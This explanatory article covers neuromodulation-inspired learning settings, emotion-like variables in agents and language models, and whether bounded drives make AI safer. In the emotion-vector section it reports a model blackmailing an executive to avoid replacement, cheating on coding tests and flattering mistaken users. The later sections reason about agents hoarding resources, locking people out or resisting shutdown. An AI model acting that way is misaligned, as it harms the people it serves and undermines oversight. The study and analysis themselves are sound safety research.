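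If two rooms have values of 5 and 4, the robot picks the better one 52 per cent of the time with β at 0.1, 73 per cent with β at 1, and 99 per cent with β at 5. Engineers often raise β gradually during training so that the agent explores early and mostly picks the highest-valued option later.

For the discount factor, OIST suggests γ = 1 − 1/n if the goal is about n steps away, which gives 0.9 for ten steps and 0.99 for a hundred. A high γ makes learning harder. With a reward of 1 at every step, the value of a state is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99, so small errors in the value estimates can outweigh the reward the agent has just received.

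Changing the discount factor γ, unlike changing the learning rate or β, can change what the agent aims for even if the reward function stays the same, which matters for safety. Suppose the robot can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 in twenty steps. The later reward is worth 0.6 now at γ = 0.9 and 4.1 at γ = 0.99, so a perfectly trained robot would take the immediate reward at the first setting and wait at the second. A change in the learning rate affects only how the agent reaches its final policy, at least in principle.

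### How the mapping has fared

The evidence for Doya's proposal is mixed for neuromodulators other than dopamine. Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues (2024) review this evidence in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* and say the proposed mapping may be too simple, though they also build on it.

Acetylcholine controls how readily connections between neurons change in several parts of the brain, and it makes neurons rely more on new input from the senses. In the striatum, its level tends to fall when dopamine rises, which suggests that it may control when dopamine can cause learning. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) cites a paper from the same year on how acetylcholine separates dopamine signals for learning from those for movement. These findings fit reasonably well with the idea that acetylcholine controls learning, although controlling when learning can happen is not quite the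 same as setting the learning rate.

The effect of noradrenaline depends on its timing. Short bursts accompany focused, consistent behaviour, as Doya proposed, but a high steady level accompanies distraction and exploration. More noradrenaline can therefore mean either more or less randomness. Lee and colleagues designed, but did not carry out, an experiment to test the link by stimulating or silencing noradrenaline neurons just before a mouse chooses between two water spouts.

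The evidence on serotonin is the most confusing. Serotonin neurons fire while rats wait for food or water, and several laboratories have found that activating them makes animals more willing to wait, which is consistent with a higher discount factor. But the same neurons also help animals switch when the better option changes, and Grossman and colleagues proposed in 2021 that they adjust the learning rate. In the same year as Doya's proposal, Daw, Kakade and Dayan (2002) argued in *Opponent interactions between serotonin and dopamine* that serotonin instead acts as dopamine's opponent. Lee and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support any single interpretation, and left serotonin out of their agent.

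Engineers can use the names differently, so readers can infer little about what a variable does from the neuromodulator it is named after. In *ZenBrain* (2026), a memory system for AI agents, the noradrenaline signal sets the learning rate, the dopamine signal encourages exploration, and the serotonin signal controls how patiently the system consolidates memories.

### Expected and unexpected uncertainty

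An agent that adjusts its own settings needs a way to tell when to change them. In 2005, Angela Yu and Peter Dayan proposed that acetylcholine and noradrenaline signal two kinds of uncertainty. *Expected uncertainty* is the variation an agent already knows about, and *unexpected uncertainty* is extra variation that arises because the situation has changed. Lee and colleagues use London's weather as an example. Temperatures vary within any season, but a change in the climate would produce readings that the seasonal pattern cannot explain.

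Normal variation and a lasting change call for opposite responses. If a dock always delivers a slightly different amount of charge, the robot should average over many visits and give the latest one little weight. If somebody has moved the dock, the robot's old experience is useless and it should learn quickly. The theory has some biological support. For example, blocking noradrenaline made people worse at a learning task when events were unexpected.

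Lee and colleagues turned the idea into an agent. It consists of an ensemble of learners, and their disagreement E stands for unexpected uncertainty. The expected uncertainty A is a running estimate of how much the returns vary. Two formulas then set the learning rate and the randomness of choice:

α = E / (E + A) and β = 1 / (average E over the actions)

If A is 4 and E is 1 for every action, the learning rate is 0.2 and β is 1. If a change in the world raises E to 12, the learning rate goes up to 0.75 and β drops to about 0.08, so the agent learns fast and chooses almost at random until the learners agree again.

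The test was a *bandit* task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between slot machines with unknown payouts. Here there were five machines, and all their payouts changed from time to time. The agent was compared with a standard softmax policy and Discounted-UCB, an algorithm that favours options whose payouts are uncertain and gives old results less and less weight. Over 210 runs, the agent lost more than both competitors just after a change but did better by the end of each period, and its total losses were lower. Versions of the agent that received the true uncertainties did better still, so errors in estimating them reduced its performance.

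This agent behaves more randomly when it is uncertain, which can be unsafe outside simple tasks. Random choices do little harm with slot machines, where the worst one loses a few points, but a robot that is unsure where the stairs are should slow down or call somebody. The designer has to choose which response the uncertainty estimate triggers. The estimate can also be too low when it matters most, since learners with the same experience may agree on a mistake.

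### Networks that control their own learning

Lee and colleagues wrote their formulas by hand, but other researchers have used training to find them. In an early example, Wilson, Cussat-Blanc and colleagues used simulated evolution to find signals that adjust learning separately in each layer of a network (*Neuromodulated Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, 2018).

Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020), in *Backpropamine*, instead used gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. Each connection has a fixed weight w and a changeable part H, which counts in proportion to a trained coefficient k:

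connection strength = w + kH

H ← H + M × (activity of the sending neuron) × (activity of the receiving neuron)

The network computes M itself at every step. If k is positive, a positive M strengthens the links between neurons that are active together, and a negative M weakens them. When M is zero, the links don't change. A second version keeps a fading record of recent joint activity, so M can strengthen a link shortly after the event that mattered, as dopamine does in animals.

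Miconi and colleagues tested this on three tasks. In the first, an agent had to work out from rewards which of four patterns was the target, with new patterns in every episode. Both versions with M learned the task, while an ordinary recurrent network and one with changeable connections but no M failed. In the second, agents searched a small maze for an invisible reward that moved between episodes, and those with M collected more than those with ungated connections. In the third, networks predicted the next word in a text. Gating reduced perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts each word, from 104.3 to 102.5 in a small model and from 62.5 to 61.4 in a larger one. Both improvements are about 1.7 per cent, a much smaller effect than on the first task.

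A network like this keeps changing after training, so a test at the start of an episode may not show how it will behave by the end. Miconi and colleagues limit the change by keeping H between −1 and 1 and resetting it to zero for each episode. Without such limits, developers would need to keep testing the agent during use.

*Learning to Continually Learn* (Beaulieu, Frati and colleagues, 2020) addresses the opposite problem, that neural networks tend to forget old tasks when they learn new ones. The system has one network that classifies images and another that multiplies the first one's internal signals by numbers between 0 and 1. A neuron whose signal is close to zero contributes little to the answer and learns little, so this gating protects what the network has already learned. On average, the gating cut the share of active neurons from 53 to 6 per cent.

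The researchers trained the gates on 963 kinds of handwritten character, then had the system learn 600 new kinds one after another from 15 examples each. It correctly classified 63.8 per cent of new examples. The previous best method, which lacked the gates, scored 18.2 per cent, or 44.2 per cent when only its last layer could learn. When the training images were shuffled, which made forgetting much less of a problem, the gated system scored 71 per cent. The gains over the previous method are large, but the experiment tested image classification rather than an agent that acts.

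*Introducing Neuromodulation in Deep Neural Networks to Learn Adaptive Behaviours* (Vecoven, Ernst and colleagues, 2018) tests agents made of two networks. One chooses actions from the current situation, and the other uses the history of actions and rewards to adjust how strongly each neuron in the first responds. In the simplest of three tasks, the agent has to hit a target that appears shifted from its true position, and it must work out the shift from its rewards. The other two tasks involve steering through an unknown wind and finding out which of two targets is harmful. Over 15 training runs, these agents learned faster and ended with higher rewards than ordinary recurrent networks of almost the same size. On the simplest task they scored 4,534, about 97 per cent of the best possible average of 4,679.

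Vecoven and colleagues also found that, in the simplest task, the control signal was almost unrelated to the hidden offset at first but came to track it closely as the agent gathered evidence. Developers might be able to monitor such a signal to see what an agent has inferred about its situation, which would be easier than reading the whole network. But in the task with two targets, the signal mixed information about the task and the agent's position, and was harder to interpret. Nobody seems to have tested this kind of monitoring as a safety measure.

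Newer designs give the controller more to adjust. In *NeuMoSync* (Razavi Rohani, Khajavi and colleagues, 2026), it sends four signals to every neuron. Two set how much the neuron relies on its current weights and on a slow average of its past weights. The third changes its response to negative inputs, and the fourth shifts its output. The controller accounts for only 5 to 8 per cent of the parameters in most of the experiments, which again used classification tasks. The networks kept their ability to learn over long series of tasks, and their largest gains over other methods were on memorising arbitrary labels.

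*Emotion-Inspired Learning Signals (EILS)* (2025) proposes similar controls for an agent trained with PPO. The learning rate rises with a stress variable, up to a fixed limit, and the agent explores more when another variable falls below its setpoint. When confidence is high, the agent makes smaller updates to its policy so that it doesn't lose a skill it has mastered. This could go wrong if the agent scores well by exploiting a loophole in its reward. Its confidence would then be high, and it would be slow to unlearn that behavior after somebody fixed the loophole.

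### Agents that set their own horizon

The discount factor, γ, has the most direct link to the worry about powerful AI agents, because a plan to gather resources or influence usually gives up some reward now for more later. Suppose a plan loses 1 unit of reward immediately and gains 100 after n steps. It is worth starting only if 100 × γⁿ is more than 1, which means a delay of at most 43 steps at γ = 0.9, 458 at 0.99 and about 4,600 at 0.999. By keeping γ low, a designer makes most long plans not worth starting, even for a very capable agent.

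An agent with a low γ has little reason to avoid harm that appears only much later, such as the sweeping robot's flat battery. The horizon is measured in steps, so its duration depends on how long each step takes. If each step is a subtask that takes an hour, a ten-step horizon is longer than a working day.

*AdaGamma* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that choose a separate discount factor for each state. A small network takes the state and outputs a γ between 0.9 and 0.999, which corresponds to horizons of about 10 to 1,000 steps. If this network were trained simply to reduce the agent's prediction errors, it could do so by lowering γ, without learning how far ahead the agent should look. Much of the error comes from the estimated value of the next state, and γ multiplies that estimate, so a lower γ can shrink the error.

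Wang and colleagues found that this does happen. When they trained the network on squared prediction errors, the average γ fell to 0.911 and hardly varied between states. Without some extra penalties in the training formula, it fell all the way to 0.9. To prevent this, they compared the agent's one-step estimate with rewards collected over several steps, using a reference discount that the network cannot directly change. The average γ was then 0.971, with about 15 times as much variation between states.

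They tested the method on three simulated tasks, with five training runs each. The table shows results for agents trained with SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The middle row shows results for an alternative method that also ended with γ at its minimum of 0.9.

| Discount | Safety task: reward | Safety task: cost | Humanoid: reward | Ant: reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.99 | 27.8 | 52.5 | 5,371 | 3,101 |
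| Collapsed to 0.9 | 27.3 | 45.8 | 616 | 1,399 |
| AdaGamma | 28.3 | 29.4 | 6,908 | 4,130 |

The cost in the safety task measures how often the agent does something unsafe on its way to a goal. AdaGamma cut this cost by 44 per cent without reducing the reward. That would be an excellent result if it held up, but with five runs each and standard deviations of 41 for the fixed discount and 19 for AdaGamma, a difference this large could easily be due to chance. The short-horizon version had only a slightly lower cost than the fixed discount, which gives little support to the idea that short-sighted agents are safer. Its reward on the humanoid task was 89 per cent lower, though, so a short horizon can limit what an agent is able to do.

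Self-adjusting discount factors are already in commercial use. Wang and colleagues ran a four-week trial with about a million users of JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, in which an agent chose which coupons to offer. The agent produced more orders per user with AdaGamma, which adjusts the discount factor, than with a fixed one, at almost the same subsidy rate. Wang and colleagues suggest that AdaGamma shifted coupons towards customers for whom planning further ahead was useful.

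A higher discount factor (γ) can also make agents work longer before they finish. In *Learning to Explore* (2026), raising γ from 0.5 to 1 steadily increased the number of steps agents took before making a final decision. Near 1, they explored too much and gathered redundant information that interfered with their decisions.

### Could training remove the caution?

A designer could try to make an agent safer by combining these mechanisms, giving it a short horizon by default and an uncertainty signal that slows it down in unfamiliar situations. But a trained controller learns whatever earns reward in training. If the reward covers only the task, the controller may learn to lengthen the horizon or disable the slowdown.

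Suppose the sweeping robot gets a reward of 1 per step at full speed and 0.5 at half speed, and a learned signal slows it down in rooms it doesn't know. In those rooms, it collides about once every thousand steps at full speed and never at half speed. If the designers set the penalty for a collision at 100, the average reward at full speed is 0.9 per step, and training will push the signal towards zero. If they set the penalty at 1,000, the average reward at full speed is zero, and training will preserve the signal. The signal therefore protects people only if the designers set a penalty that properly reflects the harm, and in that case an ordinary agent would also have a reason to slow down.

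The same reasoning applies to the horizon. On the humanoid task, the agent with γ fixed at 0.99 earned almost nine times as much reward as the one with γ fixed at 0.9. A controller that chose between those settings by total reward would pick the longer horizon even if the designers had wanted a short one for safety, because the reward doesn't include that preference.

Both effects are still conjecture. No published experiment seems to show a controller trained for reward lengthening an agent's horizon against its designers' wishes or suppressing a caution signal. The closest measured result is the collapse in AdaGamma, where the controller shortened the horizon because its training objective rewarded low prediction errors. This shows that a learned controller can exploit its training signal, but the direction of the change depended on the objective.

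These designs suggest some precautions. AdaGamma's discount network cannot output a γ above 0.999 regardless of what it learns, and a designer worried about long-term plans could set that limit much lower. Lee and colleagues' agent computes its learning rate and randomness from fixed formulas, so training for reward cannot change the formulas, although it can still affect the uncertainty estimates they use. A caution signal could work the same way, with a fixed rule that slows the agent down and learned components that never receive the task reward. A cleaning agent might still learn to avoid unfamiliar rooms, and leave them dirty, because sweeping them is slow.

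## Internal variables that work like moods and emotions

Some researchers would call the caution signal in the last example fear. Since the 1990s, they have built learning agents with internal quantities named after emotions, which rise and fall with events and change what the agent does. An *affect-like variable* is an internal quantity that works like a mood or emotion. The term doesn't imply that the agent feels anything. Large language models also contain patterns of this kind, although nobody designed them.

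### Where an agent's emotions come from

*Emotion in Reinforcement Learning Agents and Robots* (Moerland, Broekens and Jonker, 2017) surveyed 52 papers. Many of the agents in them derived emotions from their drives. In an early example by Gadanho and Hallam, happiness came from falling hunger or frequent use of the motors, sadness from low energy, and fear from collisions. Anger came from restlessness, which grew when the agent made no progress.

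Other designs combine all the drives into one measure of well-being, W = K − D, where K is a constant and D is the total drive. They treat a rise in W as happiness and a fall as unhappiness, so happiness in these designs is the same as the reward for drive reduction.

Other designs borrow from *appraisal theory*, which holds that emotions come from judging what an event means for one's goals. A program can calculate some of these judgments from the agent's history. One formula sets the relevance of a place to 1/(1 + d), where d is the estimated distance to the goal, so relevance is 1 at the goal and 0.1 nine steps away. Another scores a place by 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the agent was last there. Adding that score to the reward encourages the agent to return to places it has not visited recently.

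Designers can also model emotions with quantities that reinforcement learning agents already compute. Several designs treat a positive prediction error as joy and a negative one as distress. Salichs and Malfaz based fear of a state on the worst value the agent had ever learned there, so the agent remembered which states had been bad. Moerland and colleagues built an agent that simulates the next few steps and treats the prediction errors it expects as hope or fear.

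Designers have to decide what an agent's emotion does. Most often it adds to the reward. It can also be part of the state, as in the social robot Maggie, which learned separate action values for when it was afraid. In other agents, frustration triggers a switch to a different behaviour, or mood changes how much the agent explores. Some emotions have no effect on the agent and only show people how it is doing.

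The labels are a poor guide to these effects. Two teams linked emotions to Doya's four settings. Fear set the learning rate in one team's agent and lowered the discount factor in the other's. The second agent also learned more slowly when surprised, whereas Lee and colleagues' uncertainty-driven agent learns faster. Williams and colleagues trained two internal nodes to adjust a robot's navigation and named them only afterwards. They called one node "happy" because it responded to progress and sped the robot up, and the other "fear" because it responded to pain and novelty and slowed the robot down.

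Many of the papers reported that emotions helped agents learn faster or earn more reward. But Moerland and colleagues found that researchers mostly tested their agents in small environments of their own, and that nobody had reproduced another team's test scenario. Some papers did not explain how the agents' emotions worked. In two studies, the emotional agents also received an estimate of the distance to the goal that the ordinary agents lacked, which alone could explain their advantage.

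### Mood as a running average of surprises

A mood lasts longer than an emotion and affects how a person sees unrelated events. Eldar and Niv (2015), in *Interaction between emotional state and learning underlies mood instability*, turned this into a short learning rule. Good surprises improve the agent's mood, and the mood then changes how large the next reward seems:

perceived reward = r × fᵐ

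δ = perceived reward − v

h ← h + η_h(δ − h), and m = tanh(h)

v ← v + η_v δ

Here v is the expected reward and δ is the prediction error. h is a running average of recent prediction errors, which tanh squeezes into a mood m between −1 and 1. The two η terms are the learning rates for mood and value. With η_h at 0.1, a surprise loses half its influence on h in about seven steps. The constant f sets how mood biases the perceived reward. At f = 1, mood has no effect. Above 1, a good mood makes rewards seem larger and a bad mood makes them seem smaller. Below 1, the effect reverses.

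Suppose the sweeping robot expects a reward of 10 from each of ten rooms. A conference then fills the building and raises the reward from each room to 12. The robot visits the rooms in turn. Both learning rates are 0.1, and f is 1.2.

| Room | Mood on arrival | Perceived reward | Rise in that room's estimate | Rise without mood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 12.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.40 | 12.9 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
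| 5 | 0.74 | 13.7 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.98 | 14.3 | 0.43 | 0.20 |

By the tenth room, the robot learns more than twice as fast as it would without a mood. Eldar, Rutledge and colleagues (2016), in *Mood as Representation of Momentum*, propose that moods exist to speed up learning in this way. For example, when rain has made every fruit tree more productive, an animal learns slowly if it treats each tree as a separate surprise. A good mood leads it to expect more fruit from the next tree too. Mood also helps when a change is likely to continue, as when early fruit means that spring is coming.

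The drawback is that the robot's estimates are moving towards 14.3, although the rooms are worth only 12. As the estimates rise, the surprises shrink and the mood fades, but this may happen too late. If an estimate has reached 13 by the time the mood is back to zero, the usual reward of 12 is a disappointment. A few disappointments lower the mood to, say, −0.5, and then the same reward seems like 11. The robot now learns to expect too little, which leads to another round of good surprises.

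Whether these swings die out depends on the settings. For an agent that receives the same reward r again and again, Eldar and Niv show that the swings continue indefinitely if

f > e^((1 + η_v/η_h)/r)

With equal learning rates, the limit on f is about 1.22 for a reward r of 10 and 1.18 for a reward of 12. In the paper's simulation with r = 10 and f = 1.2, mood and expected value kept oscillating, although by this formula the swings should eventually fade because f is just under the limit.

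The limit falls as the reward grows, from 7.4 for a reward of 1 to 1.02 for a reward of 100, so a designer could make a stable agent unstable just by changing the units of its reward. A scaling factor like the 100 in the simulated quadruped's reward could start permanent swings in an agent with this kind of mood.

Eldar and Niv also looked for the bias in people. Fifty-six participants learned to play slot machines, then won or lost $7 in a wheel-of-fortune draw, then learned about a new set of machines. Among people who reported unstable moods, the winners later preferred the machines they had learned about after the draw, and the losers preferred the earlier ones. People with stable moods showed no bias. The draw did not change anyone's estimates of how often each machine paid out, which suggests that it changed how good a win seemed. The effect on choices was borderline in both groups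 tested (p = 0.05), and the experiment included only one large surprise, so it did not show the long swings that the model predicts.

The rest of the theory has better support. Eldar and colleagues cite a smartphone study of 18,420 people in which happiness depended on whether things went better than expected, not on total winnings. *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* reaches a similar conclusion. Newer models, such as those compared in *Assessing the validity and reliability of computational phenotyping of mood*, still have the influence of past events fade, and add a personal baseline and a steady drift over time.

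An agent can also get stuck in a low mood without mood swings. If it learns more from good surprises than from bad ones, its expectations stay too high. The optimistic dopamine neuron in the earlier example predicted 7.5 drops of juice when the average was 5. An agent that learned this way would be disappointed by an average of 2.5 drops, however long it practised.

### Habituation, comparison and "enough"

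People get used to good fortune and compare what they have with what they want. Dubey, Griffiths and Dayan (2022), in *The pursuit of happiness*, asked whether these habits could help an agent learn. They gave agents a reward made of three parts:

reward = w₁r + w₂(r − Q) + w₃(r − ρ)

The first part is the ordinary task reward. The second is habituation, which subtracts Q, the value the agent has already learned for that action. The third is comparison with a fixed aspiration level, ρ. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ lie between 0 and 1. Dubey and colleagues searched for the best weights and aspiration level for each environment, then scored every agent by the task reward alone.

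The agents looked for food on a seven-by-seven grid with walls, poison and traps. The table gives average scores for the best agent of each type.

| Environment | Task reward only | Habituation only | Comparison only | Habituation and comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent can stay at the food | 1,322 | 1,447 | 2,097 | 2,067 |
| Agent moves to a random place after each meal | 383 | 385 | 772 | 757 |
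| Food changes place every 1,250 steps | 840 | 1,483 | 2,669 | 2,846 |

Comparison helped because it made familiar, empty squares unattractive. With an aspiration level of 0.95, an empty square gives a reward of −0.95, so the agent soon prefers squares it has not tried. An agent with only the task reward learns nothing from an empty square and wanders at random until it finds food. This baseline is weak because it lacks the exploration bonuses that engineers often add. However, Dubey and colleagues report that comparison does more than starting the agent with optimistic value estimates, which is one common remedy.

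Agents adapted faster when the food moved if they had learned a lower value for its old location. With γ at 0.99, an agent that stays at the food and receives only the task reward learns to value that square at 100, and it takes a long time to unlearn this. With an aspiration level of 0.95, the value settles at 5. Adding habituation lowers it to about 1.04, and the agent leaves soon after the food moves.

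Dubey and colleagues treat an agent's reward at each moment as its happiness, which they acknowledge is a simplification. By that definition, the most successful agents were moderately unhappy. An agent with too low an aspiration level, such as −0.1, received a positive reward for standing on an empty square and would probably never find the food. If the level was too high, almost everything the agent did gave a negative reward, and it explored badly.

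On a larger grid, where food was harder to reach, comparison alone produced odd behaviour. In one version, each meal sent the agent back to its starting point. The agent passed through that area so often that it gave the area a very low value, and then began to avoid the food. From the square next to the food, its learned route took three steps instead of one. Adding habituation prevented this, and so did lowering the aspiration level by 10 per cent halfway through the agent's life. Agents choosing between very similar options were also constantly dissatisfied, and this did not improve their performance.

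Subtracting the same aspiration level from every reward does not change which policy is best for an agent that runs forever, so the aspiration level in this formula does not set a point at which the agent has enough. With an aspiration level of 0.9, food worth 1 gives a reward of 0.1 and food worth 2 gives 1.1, so the agent still prefers the larger meal. To create a stopping point, the designer would have to cap the reward, for example by giving no extra reward once the aspiration is met. A homeostatic drive goes further and penalises any excess.

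Habituation also makes an agent more short-sighted. Under the update rule, once learning has settled, the agent behaves as if its discount factor were γ/(1 + w₂), which is about 0.5 when γ = 0.99 and w₂ = 1. Strong habituation therefore has the same benefits and risks as a low discount factor.

A moving setpoint can more directly keep an agent from stopping when it has enough. Suppose the sweeping robot's target charge rises by one unit each time the robot reaches it. If the robot gets a reward for closing each new gap but no penalty when the gap opens, the usual ceiling on a homeostatic agent's total reward no longer holds, and the robot can keep collecting reward until the battery is full. An agent that is meant to stop needs either a fixed setpoint or firm limits on how far experience can move it.

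### Emotion representations in language models

Developers first train a language model to predict text, most of it written by people, and do not give it an equation for mood. Representing emotions helps the model predict what comes next, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. Developers then train the model to play an assistant, and it may draw on what it has learned about people in situations its instructions do not cover.

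Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for these representations in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words and had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt each one. They ran the stories back through the model and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it reads. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in neutral text. The result was an *emotion vector*, a direction in the model's internal space that corresponds to one emotion.

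The vectors responded to meaning as well as to words. In one test, the researchers changed only the dose in a user's message about taking Tylenol. As the dose became dangerous, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active.

This does not show that the vectors affect what a model does. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that researchers may be able to read an emotion from a model's activations without being able to change its output by altering those activations. Sofroniew and colleagues tested for an effect by *steering*, or adding a vector to the activations or subtracting it from them while the model runs.

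They first asked the model to choose between pairs from a list of 64 activities. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read an activity raised that activity's preference score by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered it by 303. The scores use the Elo system from chess. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had chosen one activity over another half the time, it would choose that activity about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile".

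Two further experiments concerned misconduct. In one, the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced and had learned that the executive in charge was having an affair. In the other, it had to write a program to sum a list of numbers faster than any honest solution could, but it could pass the tests with a shortcut that failed on other lists. The table shows how often the model misbehaved when the steering was about 5 per cent of the usual size of its activations.

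| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating on the sum |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible coding tasks, the cheating rate rose from about 5 per cent with strong steering against "desperate" to about 70 per cent with strong steering towards it. The effects are large, but they come from one model. The blackmail tests used an early version of that model because the released version identified the scenario as a test too often for the results to be useful.

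Adding either "happy" or "sad" reduced blackmail, so the effects did not simply depend on whether the emotion was good or bad. Adding some anger increased blackmail, but adding a lot made the model expose the affair to the whole company, so it lost its leverage. Reducing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed fewer moral doubts.

Steering towards "calm", "happy" or "loving" also made the model more likely to agree with users who were wrong, including one who believed their paintings predicted the future. Steering away from those emotions made it harsher. Too much or too little of these emotions can therefore do harm, as with a homeostatic variable, but the researchers did not find a setpoint or a mechanism that keeps the vectors near one. These representations arise from training on text and are not designed drives, and the model is not rewarded for reducing its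 desperation.

The vectors are not moods in Eldar and Niv's sense either, because they mostly track the emotion that matters for the next few words. When the model is writing a story, they track the character's emotion. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate detector for a lasting emotional state. It did well on their own dialogues, but on ordinary documents it responded most to passages with little emotional content. A lasting state could still exist in another form, since the model can use earlier parts of a conversation at any point.

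Other models have similar representations. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) found emotion directions that were consistent across layers, datasets and languages in several models. Steering shifted emotions by about 50 per cent on average in Hindi, the language with the weakest effect, and by more than 80 per cent in German theatre texts. *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) steered nine small models, and all responded in the expected direction. The measured changes ranged from 16 to 7,591, but much of that range reflects differences in the models' internal geometry, so the numbers do not show which model had the strongest emotions.

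The most useful finding for safety may be that steering towards "desperate" sometimes increased cheating without any sign of emotion in the model's reasoning, which read as calm and methodical. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) suggests monitoring the vectors, so that people can check what the model is doing when desperation spikes. It also warns that training a model to suppress emotional language could teach it to hide these states without removing them.

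### What these variables do not show about feeling

None of this work measures whether an agent feels anything. In Dubey and colleagues' agents, happiness is the reward by definition, and renaming it "score" would not change how the agents behave. Eldar and Niv compared their model's mood with what people said they felt and found a modest average correlation of 0.31. The same comparison would be much weaker evidence for a language model, because it has learned from human writing how people describe their feelings and can produce such descriptions whether or not it has feelings.

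The emotion vectors have a similar limitation. The "desperate" vector became active both when Claude read an executive's panicked email and when it planned the blackmail. An active vector shows that the model is using the concept of desperation, but not that the model feels desperate. Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say that the patterns do not imply subjective experience. The patterns do not rule it out either, since a system could have feelings that work differently from the human emotions the researchers looked for.

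## Do bounded drives weaken the push to maximise?

Some researchers expect homeostatic agents to be safer mainly because an agent with a target can reach it and stop seeking more. Pihlakas (2025) makes this case in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*. The proposed agent has several objectives, each with its own target, and its score falls with the weighted square of each deviation. Pihlakas argues that such an agent will avoid excess, because excess harms the very objective it is pursuing, and will have little reason to take extreme measures, because the stakes in each objective are limited. Pihlakas also argues that the agent can rest once it has reached its targets, and that people can then switch it off or give it new targets without resistance. These claims need separate tests, because an agent could satisfy one and not another.

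### Too much of a good thing

Pihlakas considers actively avoiding excess stricter than *mild optimisation*, the general idea of pursuing a goal without pushing it to the limit. Suppose an agent is supposed to make 100 paperclips. If its score is the number of paperclips up to a cap of 100, a million paperclips score the same as 100, and the agent has no reason to stop at 100. If its score is instead minus the squared deviation from 100, making a million paperclips lowers the score by almost a trillion points.

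This first claim is true by construction, as long as the agent actually pursues the formula. (The language models in *BioBlue* had a target in their prompts and sometimes went far past it.) But the penalty for excess applies only to variables in the formula. A robot with a target only for its charge isn't penalised for collecting spare batteries, money or keys to the building, any of which could help it stay charged.

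For instrumental objectives such as money, Pihlakas proposes diminishing returns, which would slow accumulation but not stop it. A designer could also set a target for money, but nobody can list everything else that might be useful to a capable agent.

### A ceiling on gains, none on losses

An agent's return can't exceed the drive it starts with, so long shots are unattractive. Suppose an agent is 3 units from its target, with a drive of 9, and is considering a drastic plan that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing it to the target and otherwise changes nothing. The plan's expected return is only 0.009. An agent whose return is the number of paperclips it has would give up 100,000 certain paperclips for a 1 in 1,000 chance of a billion, because the expected return of that chance is a million.

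Losses have no such limit if the deviation can keep growing. Suppose drive is the squared deviation, and an agent at its setpoint faces a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending up 100 units away. Its expected drive is 10, slightly worse than the 9 it would have if it were 3 units off, so it would accept a certain deviation of 3 units to remove the risk. If it could end up 1,000 units away, it would accept a certain deviation of 31. The agent may therefore take extreme measures to prevent a loss, although it would never do so for a gain.

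Some variables have physical limits. The sweeping robot's battery cannot go below empty, which is 7 units under its target, so its drive cannot exceed 49. For variables without such limits, the designer could cap the drive, say at 100. This would stop the agent from overreacting to remote dangers. But an agent already 10 units from its target would lose nothing by drifting to 50 units away, so it would have no reason to limit the damage once things had gone badly wrong.

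A setpoint that the agent can never reach may take all of its attention, much as the wrongly entered motor temperature took the robot's whole energy budget. Pihlakas calls such a setpoint a "negative utility monster". Even a safety target could become one if the agent used all its resources to check that it was safe. Pihlakas sensibly suggests abandoning impossible targets and building diminishing returns into safety measures too, though somebody has to decide which targets are impossible.

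Pihlakas also expects an agent's other objectives to keep it from putting too much effort into one. They will if the objectives compete. But if an action helps one objective without affecting the others, they give the agent no reason to avoid it, however drastic it is.

### The value of undisturbed surroundings

With a squared drive, the cost of uncertainty has a simple form:

expected drive = (average deviation)² + variance

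An agent is still penalised for variance when its average deviation is zero. Suppose that people moving around the building push the sweeping robot's motor temperature 2 units up or down at random on every step, and that the robot corrects each deviation before the next one. Its average deviation is zero, but its expected drive is 4 per step. If it could lock everybody out, it would avoid this penalty for as long as it ran.

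How much effort the robot would put into this depends on the form of the reward. At γ = 0.99, the saving adds 400 to the discounted return if the reward is minus the drive, but only 4 if the reward is the reduction in the drive. A much smaller penalty for effort would therefore be enough to deter a robot with the second kind of reward from taking control of its surroundings, though the penalty could also lead it to neglect maintenance, like the robot that never rested its motor.

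Recurring needs increase the risk further. Pihlakas notes that a goal can be bounded at each moment but unbounded over time, and gives the example of novelty, which a person can have enough of today and want again tomorrow. Similarly, an agent that needs only a modest amount of food each day could have reason to hoard a good deal to secure its supply for the next century.

### Resting, and being switched off

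If an agent's regulated variables are on target, with no disturbance and no uncertainty about their values, no action can improve its score. Any action that leaves those variables unchanged, including a harmful one, scores the same as doing nothing, so the formula does not quite imply Pihlakas's conclusion that the agent will stay idle. The designer has to break the tie, for example by adding a small penalty for every action.

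Whether an agent has a reason to resist being switched off depends partly on when it happens. If the reward is drive reduction, switching the agent off has the same effect on its total reward as holding it at its final deviation forever. A robot at its setpoint therefore loses nothing, and it does better switched off if it expects more disturbances. A robot that is 3 units below its setpoint and about to recharge would lose up to 9 in reward. This assumes that nothing after shutdown affects the score. If the target is 100 paperclips in a bin and the bin still counts after shutdown, the agent has a reason to stay on and guard it.

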